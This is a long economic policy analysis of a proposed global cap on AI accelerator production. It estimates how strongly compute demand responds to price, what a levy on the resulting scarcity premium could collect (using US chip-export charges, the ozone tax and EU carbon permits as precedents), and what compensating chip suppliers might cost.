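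The November rule also caused rents in the two countries to diverge. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while American rents fell about 7% between October and late November. Growing worldwide demand should have pushed both in the same direction, so the gap of about 17 percentage points is better evidence of a supply effect than either change alone. But the two periods don't match exactly, and American rents had other reasons to fall, including the chips Anthropic gave back. The rule also moved supply from Chinese customers to others, while a global cap would reduce supply for everyone.

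### How much a cap might raise the price

In all three markets, the price reflects growth in demand as well as the limit on supply. If demand at a given price grows by a factor g while supply grows by a factor h, the price rises by a factor of

r = (g/h)<sup>1/e</sup>

where e is the elasticity. Rental indices give r, and company reports give a rough idea of h. That leaves g and e, and one equation can't determine both. The 38% rise in one-year H100 rents could mean that demand outgrew supply by 54%, if the elasticity is 1.33, or by only 18%, if it is 0.5.

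Sudden price jumps at least rule out some combinations of elasticity and demand growth. B200 rents rose by 114% between early March and late April. If supply stayed the same and the elasticity was 1.33, demand must have grown 2.8-fold in about six weeks, which is hard to believe. With an elasticity of 0.3, demand need only have grown by 26%. Buyers of computing time therefore probably respond very little to price over a few weeks. They have contracts and products that need it and can't redesign their software quickly, though under a lasting cap they would have years to adjust.

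Tunguz links the jumps to demand. Every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a rise in B200 rents, though he notes that deliveries of new chips mattered too. Releases were so frequent that some would probably have coincided with price rises anyway. SemiAnalysis also attributes the shortage mainly to demand, especially for AI agents that write software. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But that return is an average, and the customers who get the least from each hour of computing are the first to leave when rents go up. By November some AI developers already had more servers than they needed.

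Judging by these shortages, a cap that halves output could plausibly raise prices by anywhere from 40% to about 190%. The low figure is close to the 38% extra rent that a new chip would earn in the example without demand growth. It is also close to the rise in one-year H100 rents, but only by coincidence, since the supply of H100s was not halved. The high figure comes from the B200's short-term rents between March and September, which later fell and probably exaggerate what buyers would pay for years of use. Prices in China rose more, but at an elasticity of 1.33, a price 5.5 times normal corresponds to a supply cut of about 90%.

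| Price rise after output halves | Premium, % of former revenue | Premium minus the supply chain's lost margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | −22.5% |
| 85% | 42.5% | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | +7.5% |
| 190% | 95% | +52.5% |

With the supply chain's margin at 85%, the price would have to rise by 85% for the premium to match what suppliers lose. That is well within the range of price increases during the shortages, so we can't tell from them whether a cap would pay for itself. Unless demand kept growing as fast as it did in 2026, the low end of that range deserves more weight for the first years, when most of the chips in use would predate the cap.

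## How strongly buyers respond to price

We can't work out the elasticity from prices during the shortages alone, but economists have tried to measure it for tokens, the short pieces of text AI companies use to bill for their models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for accelerators, so we have to start from the token estimates and convert them.

### What studies of token prices have measured

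Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices and daily usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. Their estimates cover only open-source models, which anyone may host, so several providers sell the same model at different prices. The prices of closed models rarely change.

Their regression relates the logarithm of the tokens a provider sells in a day to the logarithm of its price, adjusting for speed, delay and the length of text the provider accepts. The coefficient on price is the elasticity. It was 0.55 when they adjusted only for the date, but that understates the response to price because better models both cost more and sell more. When they compared only providers of the same model, it rose to 1.08. Their preferred version also adjusts for each provider's usual popularity,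 so it measures how much more of a model a provider sells on days when its price is unusually low relative to its rivals'. That version gives an elasticity of 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

An elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for a cap, because it includes developers who simply switch to another provider of the same model. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, so part of the measured response isn't a buyer's decision. The estimate could also be too low, because providers may raise prices when demand for their service is strong, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues say they could not fully eliminate this problem.

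They give no long-run estimate, though they think the response could be larger over several years because companies take time to decide how to use AI. Past prices and usage don't provide an estimate either. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years while usage grew enormously, but models also improved, and the average price paid per token stayed fairly stable in 2025 as customers moved to better ones.

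*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper by Lisk (2026), includes closed models. Because their prices rarely change, Lisk combined models into 20 groups by company and class (flagship, balanced or value). A group's average price changes as customers switch between its models. Lisk estimates that a group loses about 0.78% of its usage when its average price rises by 1%. This estimate depends on how many tokens people might buy but don't, which nobody observes. Lisk assumed that OpenRouter's actual usage was half of the potential market. If it were two thirds, the estimated loss would be 1.10%.

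Lisk's equations also imply that if every price on OpenRouter rose by 1% at once, usage would fall by only about 0.1%. That figure depends largely on the assumed market size, but the gap between 0.1 and 0.78 shows how much of the measured response can come from buyers switching between sellers.

A September 2025 report by Anthropic compares tasks instead of sellers. In a sample of one million exchanges between businesses' software and its Claude models, tasks that cost 1% more had 0.29% less usage, after Anthropic adjusted for the type of task. Anthropic calls this result preliminary and points out that it doesn't measure how customers respond to competitors' prices. It also doesn't show how usage would change if all tasks became more expensive at once.

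*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic (an elasticity below 1), although hobbyists care a lot about cost. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's customers are probably heavy users trying to save money, so the average buyer may respond less to price.

### What the price cuts of 2026 show

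In summer 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, Terra and Luna, and OpenRouter added a temporary discount. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, Terra became 60% cheaper and its daily usage rose 5.6-fold, while Luna became 90% cheaper and its usage rose 13.8-fold. These changes imply elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1. But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models, and the rest from other OpenAI models. When the temporary discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined daily usage over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount, so demand for them must also have been growing for other reasons.

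The market-making firm Citadel Securities has argued that demand for AI as a whole is elastic. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) reports that average token prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August, while the 1% of American firms that use AI most intensively spent 49% more per employee in July than in June. If we combine the two figures, these firms bought about 2.5 times as many tokens, which implies an elasticity of 1.8. Accelerator rents held up while tokens became cheaper, so Flight concludes that the extra usage kept the chips busy.

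The spending data come from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, and its next monthly update weakened the argument. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows that spending per employee at the same group of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that between 1 August and early September, the effective price of tokens fell 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. If the average price fell 30%, these firms bought about 29% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of 0.7.

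Neither month gives a reliable estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. Some of July's growth in spending would have happened without lower prices, and August's figures may be affected by the many engineers who take holidays then. Average prices also fall when customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price. Ramp found that companies were steering employees away from the most advanced models by default. Smaller models generally need less computing per token, so the 29% increase in tokens may not have required any more chips.

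Price increases would be a better guide to how buyers would respond to a cap. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Google scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December. The change in the models' usage will be useful evidence, but some of it may reflect customers switching to cheaper rivals rather than using less AI.

### Values that modellers assume

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, use an elasticity of 0.7 to project the electricity American AI data centres will need by 2050, and test 0.2 and 1.2 as alternatives. They chose a range of 0.2–0.7 with reference to studies of internet services and Bitcoin, and argue that computing and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. They did not estimate any of the three values from AI usage.

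That may be true for customers, but it isn't true of AI companies' costs. Tunguz cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms like Anthropic spend about 2.3 times as much on computing as on staff. In the electricity model, the choice of elasticity changes the result by less than 5%. The choice matters far more under a cap that halves output, where raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 1.2 reduces the price increase from 169% to 78%.

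| Source | Elasticity | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | 1.11 | Measured between providers of the same model |
| Lisk | 0.78 or 1.10 | Measured between groups of models, with an assumed market size |
| Lisk, all prices rising together | 0.1 | Calculated from the same equations |
| Anthropic | 0.29 | Measured between tasks |
| OpenRouter's discounts | 1.1 and 1.9 | Calculated from sales of two models |
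| Ramp's spending data | 1.8 (July), 0.7 (August) | Calculated from averages |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.7, with tests at 0.2 and 1.2 | Assumed |

### From tokens to chips

Suppose chips account for $40 of every $100 that customers pay for tokens. If chips become 10% more expensive and AI companies pass on the cost, tokens become 4% more expensive. With a token elasticity of 1, customers buy about 4% fewer tokens, so AI companies need about 4% fewer chips.

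AI companies will also try to produce each token with fewer chips. They can hire engineers to make their software more efficient, for example, or offer smaller models. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company reduces its use of chips relative to other inputs when chips become 1% more expensive relative to them. The standard formula for the elasticity of demand for an input is

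e = k × t + (1 − k) × σ

where k is the input's share of the final price, t is the elasticity of demand for the final product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. It assumes that sellers pass on their costs and can buy other inputs at an unchanged price. In the example, k is 0.4 and t is 1. If σ is 0.5, then e = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so a 10% increase in the price of chips reduces demand for them by about 7%. Users who buy fewer tokens account for four points of that, and more economical use of chips accounts for the other three.

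The $40 is a rough guess. If computing and staff were an AI company's only costs, computing would make up 70% of the total, based on the Goldman Sachs estimate. Nvidia's equipment accounts for about 80% of the cost of a new data centre, but the price of computing also covers electricity and the cloud operator's profit. If chips and the equipment sold with them make up 60% of that price, they account for about 42% of an AI company's costs. A cap would increase that share. If chips doubled in price and AI companies couldn't use anything else in their place, chips would account for $80 of every $140 spent, or 57%.

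There is even less evidence about σ. Software can save a lot of computing. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI attributes its price cuts, 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, to improvements that made the models more efficient to run. But OpenAI made these improvements without a cap, so they don't show how much more computing it would save if chips were more expensive. Moving customers to smaller models may be easier. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, Tunguz (2026) calculates that mid-priced models had 96% of the measured intelligence of the most expensive ones in August 2026, at about 40% of the cost.

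Switching to older chips such as the H100 wouldn't help AI companies avoid the higher price of computing, because a cap would raise the rent for those too.

The formula gives a weighted average of t and σ, so chip demand can be more elastic than token demand only if AI companies can save chips more easily than users can do without tokens. If t and σ are both 1, the chip elasticity is also 1. A chip elasticity of 1.5 would require something like a token elasticity of 1.8, which is the figure from July's spending data, and a σ of 1.3.

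This conversion doesn't cover the chips that companies use to train new models, because nobody buys tokens from a model still in training. If investors give a company a fixed sum for training and it spends the whole sum on chips, doubling the price halves the number it can buy, so the elasticity for those chips is exactly 1.

### What buyers could pay

Budgets limit how far the price can rise. Suppose a cloud operator has $50 billion for a new data centre, enough for a gigawatt, and a cap lets it buy only half the chips. At today's prices, half a gigawatt costs $25 billion, of which $20 billion is for chips and equipment and the rest is for buildings and power supply. The operator can therefore bid up to $25 billion more for the scarce chips. The chips and equipment would then cost $45 billion, or 2.25 times as much. Halving the quantity at that price implies an elasticity of about 0.85.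 At a lower elasticity, buyers would have to spend more in total than they do now.

| Elasticity | Cost of half a gigawatt after output halves (a full gigawatt now costs $50 billion) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | $207 billion |
| 0.5 | $85 billion |
| 0.7 | $59 billion |
| 1.0 | $45 billion |
| 1.5 | $37 billion |

The first two rows are hard to believe for a lasting cap, although buyers may respond that little to price over a few weeks. An elasticity of 0.7 requires budgets to grow by 18%, which would not be unusual in this market. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in total capital investment in 2026, according to Tunguz, and still expects to be short of capacity.

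The estimates from company accounts imply that buyers across the whole market spend about $540 billion a year on accelerators and the equipment sold with them. If that is 80% of their data-centre spending, their budgets total about $675 billion a year. Unless those budgets grew, a cap that halved output could raise a premium of at most about $340 billion a year.

Revenue from AI is still much smaller than this spending. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at $47 billion, at their latest pace. Their combined revenue is about a sixth of what the industry spends on chips. The largest cloud companies took in $106.3 billion from cloud services in the second quarter of 2026, according to Flight, or about $425 billion a year. But that figure includes ordinary computing and storage, as well as payments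 from AI companies, so we can't add it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Much of the money for chips must come from investors, lenders and the profits of other businesses, in the expectation that AI revenue will keep growing.

Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its president then questioned whether the spending was worth it. If customers like Uber stick to a fixed budget, doubling token prices would halve the number of tokens they buy.

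The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 makes it harder for companies to raise money for chips by selling stock, and may make lenders more cautious. Smaller cloud operators are especially exposed because many borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. Even before the fall, Roytburg reported that Morgan Stanley considered up to $300 billion of these operators' bonds vulnerable if token prices didn't keep up.

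A cut in buyers' budgets reduces the maximum premium by a larger percentage. If the operator has $40 billion instead of $50 billion, it can bid $15 billion extra for the chips instead of $25 billion, so a 20% budget cut reduces the maximum premium by 40%. The fall in shares doesn't necessarily make buyers more sensitive to price, but they will want fewer chips at any given price. A cap that began after such a slump would therefore raise less money at every elasticity.

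### A low, a middle and a high value

A reasonable low value is 0.7. It fits a market in which users buy proportionally fewer tokens as prices rise and AI companies have limited ways to save chips. It also requires only a moderate increase in budgets. Kim and colleagues use the same number, but that adds little support. Several of the token measurements are well below 0.7, but they compare tasks or rely on an assumed market size, and buyers would have years to adjust to a cap.

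The middle value is 1, which means buyers spend the same total on chips whatever the price, as they would with a fixed chip budget. It is slightly higher than the 0.85 implied by a fixed budget for whole data centres, which allows for those budgets to shrink a little. It is also close to the 1.07 implied by Nvidia's margin and an 80% market share, assuming Nvidia charges its most profitable price.

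An elasticity of 1.5 is a suitable high value because, over the years of a cap, engineers could write more efficient software and customers could learn which tasks a small model can handle. It is also near the top of Demirer and colleagues' confidence interval, which is probably too high for the market as a whole. If output were halved, the supply chain would break even at an elasticity of 1.13, so the premium would exceed suppliers' lost margin at the low and middle values but not at the high one.

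In the first years of a cap, even an elasticity of 1.5 could be too low for new chips. In the earlier example without demand growth, a new chip earned 38% more rent after production halved, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 2.2.

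## What governments have collected from restricted markets

The public fund's revenue depends on the size of the premium, which the elasticity of demand determines, and on the capture rate, the share of the estimated rent that reaches the fund. The closest precedents are US charges on AI chips sold to China, a US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the European Union's carbon market.

### A 15% share of sales to China

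In April 2025 the American government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China and AMD from selling a similar chip, the MI308. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump agreed on 6 August that sales would resume and Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The Commerce Department approved the export licences two days later. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same terms as Nvidia.

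RCR Wireless' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China* cites a *New York Times* forecast that the Treasury could receive up to $2 billion a year, based on the two companies' past sales. That would have required about $13 billion of sales a year. This looked achievable because Nvidia thought it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if the political problems went away, according to Fortune (2025). The government would have received $300–750 million from those sales.

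Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under the licences, according to the annual report it filed in February 2026 (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*). The government's share would be $9 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, so it would have owed up to $59 million. The two amounts together are about 3% of the forecast.

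The government may have received even less than this. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reports that Nvidia maintained it did not have to pay until it saw a real regulatory document. The company also warned investors that a request for part of its revenue could lead to litigation. At the end of August 2025, the government still had not published a rule.

But the missing rule explains little of the gap. China did not want the chips, so 15% of the sales revenue would have been almost nothing even with a rule in place. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) describes how Chinese officials warned companies against using Nvidia's products in government-related work, state media attacked the H20, and regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks. One analyst Gordon interviewed expected Chinese technology companies to keep buying anyway because they needed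 the computing power, but that prediction was wrong for the H20.

### How officials avoided the ban on export taxes

The American constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center concludes that the 15% payment was in effect an export tax and appears to be unconstitutional. Neither the companies nor the administration called it a tax, perhaps to suggest that the payments were voluntary, which is hard to accept if Nvidia could not get a licence without agreeing to pay. Avoiding the word "tax" probably wouldn't have helped in court, since the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo in 1998 even though the government called it a user fee.

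For the more powerful H200, officials used an import tariff instead. On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and gives no revenue forecast.

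White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how an import tariff can apply to chips made in Asia and bound for China. To get an export licence, the seller must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and the tariff is due when they enter the country. Importers can reclaim some American duties when they re-export goods, but not this one.

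This design avoids the constitutional objection but doesn't resolve it, because a court could still decide that the tariff is an export tax in practice. The tariff applies almost entirely to chips that will leave the country. It covers only processors within two narrow bands of performance and memory bandwidth, and exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products, industry and public agencies. White & Case notes that the instructions don't specify how importers should prove that they qualify for an exemption.

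### What the 25% tariff brought in

The United States issued its first H200 licence in February 2026, but China was slow to let the chips in. By May, American officials had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved any imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In the quarter that ended that month, licensed shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion.

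Sales then picked up for one quarter. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began admitting some deliveries in August. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle (2026), puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, and it left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

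Neither Nvidia nor the Treasury seems to have published the amount of tariff paid. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would be $600 million, and the earlier shipments could add as much as $220 million, so the total by late 2026 is at most about $800 million. It could be lower, because customs charges the tariff on the declared import value, which may be less than the price the Chinese customer paid.

James reports that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips. If ten companies had each bought that many at about $25,600 per chip, the tariff would have raised $6.4 billion. The government collected no more than 13% of that, though some buyers would probably not have bought their full allowance.

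*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that China had refused most deliveries before Nvidia halted sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. James adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. The American rule of 16 November against serving Chinese customers from foreign data centres may have made that part much less useful.

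The rule also shows that revenue mattered little to the government. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre sales next year, although Nvidia thinks other customers will take the chips. A 25% charge on those sales would have raised $11–15 billion, but the government chose to close the market instead. Governments that cap chips for safety could likewise tighten the cap even if that reduced the fund's income.

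The exemptions reduced tariff revenue even more than China's refusals did. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion, and licensed sales to China were 2% of that. If the tariff had applied to all data-centre sales, and sales had stayed the same, it would have raised $26.9 billion in three months instead of $0.6 billion.

The tariff worked surprisingly well on the chips it covered. In August, Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. An H200 that sells for $25,600 costs Nvidia about $3,480, so a tariff of $6,400 takes 29% of Nvidia's margin and leaves it more than $15,000 per chip, which was enough for Nvidia to keep selling. But the company had already written off $0.4 billion of H200 stock and purchase commitments, so it had reason to accept a lower profit than it would on a chip that other customers were waiting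 to buy.

All of this money came from the existing margin. The government took nothing from the traders who sold smuggled B300 servers in China for several times the factory price, although they earned the largest scarcity premium there.

### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

The American ozone tax is a closer precedent, because it applied to goods whose production was already capped. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators and clean circuit boards, and of halons, which were used to put out fires. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave American producers free permits in proportion to what they had made in 1986. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States. The EPA estimated that the limits would raise prices and give producers a windfall of $1.8–7.2 billion by 2000.

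Congress responded in 1989 with a tax that began the following January. The rate was $1.37 per pound, multiplied by a factor for the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, had a factor of 1 and had sold for less than a dollar a pound, so the tax more than doubled its price. CFC-113, a cleaning solvent with a factor of 0.8, was taxed at about $1.10 a pound. A levy per H100-equivalent would likewise charge more for a more powerful chip. Congress later raised the basic rate in steps to $5.35 in 1995, with another 45 cents every year after that.

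The tax raised roughly $3 billion in its first five years. That is between 42% and 167% of the EPA's windfall estimate, a range too wide to show what share of the windfall the tax captured. The revenue and the estimate also cover different periods, and governments later moved the end of CFC production up to 1996, which would have made the windfall larger than the EPA expected.

Production figures are more informative. In the early 1990s, American companies made less of the chemicals than their permits allowed. Unused permits have no scarcity value, so the cap was no longer keeping prices up, and the tax must have taken nearly all of the premium the cap would have created. Output fell below the cap because the tax had risen above that premium. This was not a problem, because the purpose was to get rid of the chemicals, but it would be more of a problem for a chip fund that needed the revenue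 to pay compensation.

Congress also taxed stocks of CFCs that dealers already held. Without this tax, a dealer who bought a million pounds of CFC-12 in December 1994, when the tax was $4.35 a pound, and sold it in January at a price that reflected the new rate of $5.35 would have gained $1 million. With it, the dealer owed the difference on everything in the warehouse on 1 January. Cloud operators would have a similar reason to buy accelerators before a cap, and the same kind of tax could cover unsold chips. A charge on chips already running in data centres could more than double the fund's revenue, because in the earlier example without demand growth, the owners of those chips gained about $1.60 for every dollar of premium on the first year's new chips. This charge would also be much harder to pass, because it would fall on companies that had bought their chips before anyone proposed a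 levy.

Manufacturers could have avoided the tax by using untaxed CFCs abroad and shipping the finished products to the United States, so Congress also taxed many imported goods that contained the chemicals or were made with them, including electronics. A tax on AI chips would need a similar rule for chips imported inside servers.

Smuggling reduced revenue more. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making CFCs, so new CFC-12 remained cheap and legal there. Recycled chemicals were exempt from the tax, so smugglers labelled new ones as recycled. Mid-1990s estimates put illegal imports at 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year. At the 1995 rate, the tax on that amount would have been $118–236 million, compared with average receipts of around $600 million a year. The real loss was smaller, because some buyers would have gone without CFCs at the full price.

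A global cap on accelerators should leak less than this, because no country could legally make untaxed chips, and secret production would require a chip plant, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. But a single server is small and can be worth millions of dollars, so smugglers would have much more to gain per kilogram than they did with refrigerants.

### The European carbon market

Since 2005 the EU has capped the carbon dioxide that power stations and large factories may emit. Each permit covers one tonne, and companies can trade them. At first, governments gave away at least 95% of the permits.

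Power companies still charged their customers for the permits they had received for free, and governments collected hardly any of that money. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne sells for €20, and a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes for every megawatt-hour of electricity. Generating a megawatt-hour uses up permits the owner could have sold for €18, so the owner will run the plant only if the price of electricity covers that €18 as well as the coal. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch companies passed on 60–100% of the permits' value. The consultancy Point Carbon expected power companies in five countries to gain €23–71 billion between 2008 and 2012.

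From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits at auction. In 2008 the European Commission thought auctions could raise as much as €50 billion a year by 2020. They raised about €3.6 billion in 2013, when recession and a surplus of permits had pushed the price below €5, and less than €20 billion in 2020. After the EU withdrew part of the surplus and tightened the cap, revenue climbed to a record of about €44 billion in 2023, then fell to about €39 billion in 2024.

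EU rules set aside around 57% of carbon permits for auction. Most of the rest go free to factories that might otherwise move abroad. The market has thousands of participants, so no single company can do much to hold down the auction price, and governments get close to the full market value of each permit they sell. They therefore collect a little over half of the total value of all permits. Chip companies would ask for free permits under a global cap on chips, but these would be harder to justify because a factory could not escape the cap by moving.

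Auctions also miss some of the gain. When permits make electricity from coal and gas more expensive, owners of nuclear plants and dams can charge the higher price too, and they need no permits. Owners of installed accelerators would be in the same position.

### What raised and lowered the share

| Charge | Forecast or benchmark | Collected | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of H20 and MI308 sales | up to $2 billion a year | at most $68 million on known sales | China discouraged purchases, and the US published no rule |
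| 25% tariff on H200s | $6.4 billion if ten buyers used full allowances | at most $0.8 billion | China refused most deliveries |
| Ozone tax | windfall of $1.8–7.2 billion by 2000 | roughly $3 billion in 1990–1994 | smuggling, though the tax took nearly all the premium on legal sales |
| EU permits, free | €23–71 billion windfall in 2008–2012 | almost nothing | governments gave the permits away |
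| EU permits, mostly auctioned | up to €50 billion a year by 2020 | under €20 billion in 2020, €39 billion in 2024 | low permit prices and free permits for industry |

The ozone tax probably had the highest capture rate on legal sales. It had a published statutory rate and few exemptions for ordinary uses of CFCs, and the tax authority could collect most of the money from five companies. The accelerator industry is similarly concentrated. Four designers use nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, and officials could count modules at a few packaging plants.

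A tax is easier to collect when there are few producers, but an auction can fail. The EU's auctions work because no bidder dominates them, while a dominant chip seller could raise its own price until permits were worth almost nothing. The European experience is therefore good evidence that governments lose revenue by giving permits away, but weaker evidence that they would capture it by auctioning chip permits. A percentage levy is safer, and Nvidia's experience with the H200 suggests that a seller with a large margin will keep selling under one.

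The China charges failed mainly because the United States wanted the revenue and China could keep its companies from buying. Under a global cap, both governments would have agreed to the system, but they would still have to settle where the levy is due. Most accelerators come from Taiwan, and many go straight to data centres outside the United States, so an American import tariff would not apply to those. If every country charged the same rate on installation, or if officials collected the levy at the packaging plant, companies would gain nothing by rerouting shipments. The Tax Policy Center's warning about sales through middlemen applies to a charge on a single destination, which buyers elsewhere can avoid.

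### A range for accelerators

We can estimate a capture rate for the scarcity premium by multiplying the share of the premium that arises on chips the levy covers, the share of that amount the levy is set to take, and the share of the money due that officials collect.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium on chips the levy covers | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Share of that premium the levy takes | 40% | 65% | 85% |
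| Share of the money due that officials collect | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Capture rate | 22% | 50% | 77% |

The low value for coverage assumes that the levy misses the 20% of the market outside Nvidia and that exemptions remove another 10%. Much of that 20% is chips that Google and Amazon use themselves. If officials gave these TPUs and Trainium chips a taxable value, coverage could reach 85% even with some exemptions. The high value assumes almost no exemptions, which neither the EU nor the United States has achieved.

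The more room the levy leaves for prices to fall, the smaller the share of the premium it can take. In the invented market where halving output raised the price from $100 to $168, officials would set the levy at about 26% of the price to take 65% of the premium. If weaker demand then lowered the price by 19%, to about $136, the levy would equal the whole premium, and after any further fall a single seller would start to hold chips back. A levy set to take 40% of the premium would leave room for a 29% fall in the price, and one set to take 85% would leave room for only a 9% fall. Chip prices should move less than the rents that fell 30–40% in November, because buyers expect to use a chip for years. Even so, a levy that left room for only a 9% fall would need frequent revision.

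The collection figures are mostly judgement. CFC smuggling suggests that losses of 20% are possible even in a country with competent customs officers, but the small number of chip plants suggests that a global cap could lose less.

A levy could therefore reasonably be expected to collect 20–75% of the premium, with 50% as the middle value. The EU collects a similar share today, but this is only weak support for the 50% figure, because the EU loses revenue by giving permits away, while a chip levy would lose it because governments set the rate cautiously. A levy could raise more than 75% of the premium if it also took part of suppliers' existing margin, as the H200 tariff did, but suppliers would then ask for that money back as compensation.

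Even the low end assumes that the United States and China both enforce the levy. If either country told its companies not to pay, or gave its producers free permits, the capture rate could fall to a few per cent, as it did with the H20.

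## What compensation and verification would cost

A fund that collected half the scarcity premium would have to compensate the companies and countries that lose from the cap. It would also have to pay for verification, which includes the inspectors, cameras and records that show whether everyone is complying. Both costs depend on how far the cap cuts production. This section uses the example of a cap that halves accelerator production from its pace in the quarter to October 2026.

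### Paying for today's profits

Suppliers' margin on accelerators is about $460 billion a year, so halving output would cost them up to $230 billion a year at today's prices. Nvidia would lose about $160 billion of that, the other chip designers $30 billion, the memory makers $28 billion and TSMC $12 billion. An estimate based on the cost of parts gives a lower total margin, about $370 billion, which would reduce the maximum loss to $185 billion. Suppliers would also keep any of the scarcity premium that the fund didn't collect, and governments could subtract that amount from the suppliers' compensation claims.

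The choice of base year matters more than any of these corrections. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. If the rest of the industry grew about as fast, suppliers were earning a margin of roughly $230 billion a year in autumn 2025, which is also what they would earn on half of today's output at today's prices. A government that guaranteed companies their 2025 profits would therefore owe them almost nothing, but guaranteeing their October 2026 profits would cost it $230 billion a year. American regulators based permits for ozone-depleting chemicals on production in 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol. An early base year also gives companies no reason to make extra chips to increase their claims.

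Governments would also have to decide how long to pay. Nvidia might not keep a 75% gross margin for another decade even without a cap, which is a reason to reduce the payments over time. Payments that started at $230 billion and fell by $46 billion each year would total $690 billion over five years. Paying the full $230 billion every year of a ten-year cap would cost $2.3 trillion.

Governments may not have to compensate chip companies for lost profits. American export controls led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips in 2025, and the company doesn't seem to have received any compensation. But a global cap needs several governments to agree, and each will be lobbied by its own chip companies. If governments do pay compensation, it will probably be to secure agreement to the cap rather than to meet a legal obligation.

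### Paying for growth that companies expected

Companies will argue that today's profits are the wrong baseline because they were about to earn more. Nvidia's growth forecast implies revenue of about $740 billion next fiscal year, 60% above its pace in the October quarter, which was already well above the average for the year. If the whole supply chain's margin grew by 60%, it would reach about $735 billion a year. Half of today's output would earn $230 billion a year, so companies would claim the difference of $505 billion a year.

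Some of the forecast growth comes from higher prices, which a cap would not take away, and some may never happen. If governments accepted only half the forecast growth, the claim would fall to about $370 billion.

Whether compensation is based on current or expected profit matters most under a milder cap. If governments froze production at its October pace, suppliers would keep all their current profit but lose $140–275 billion a year in expected profit.

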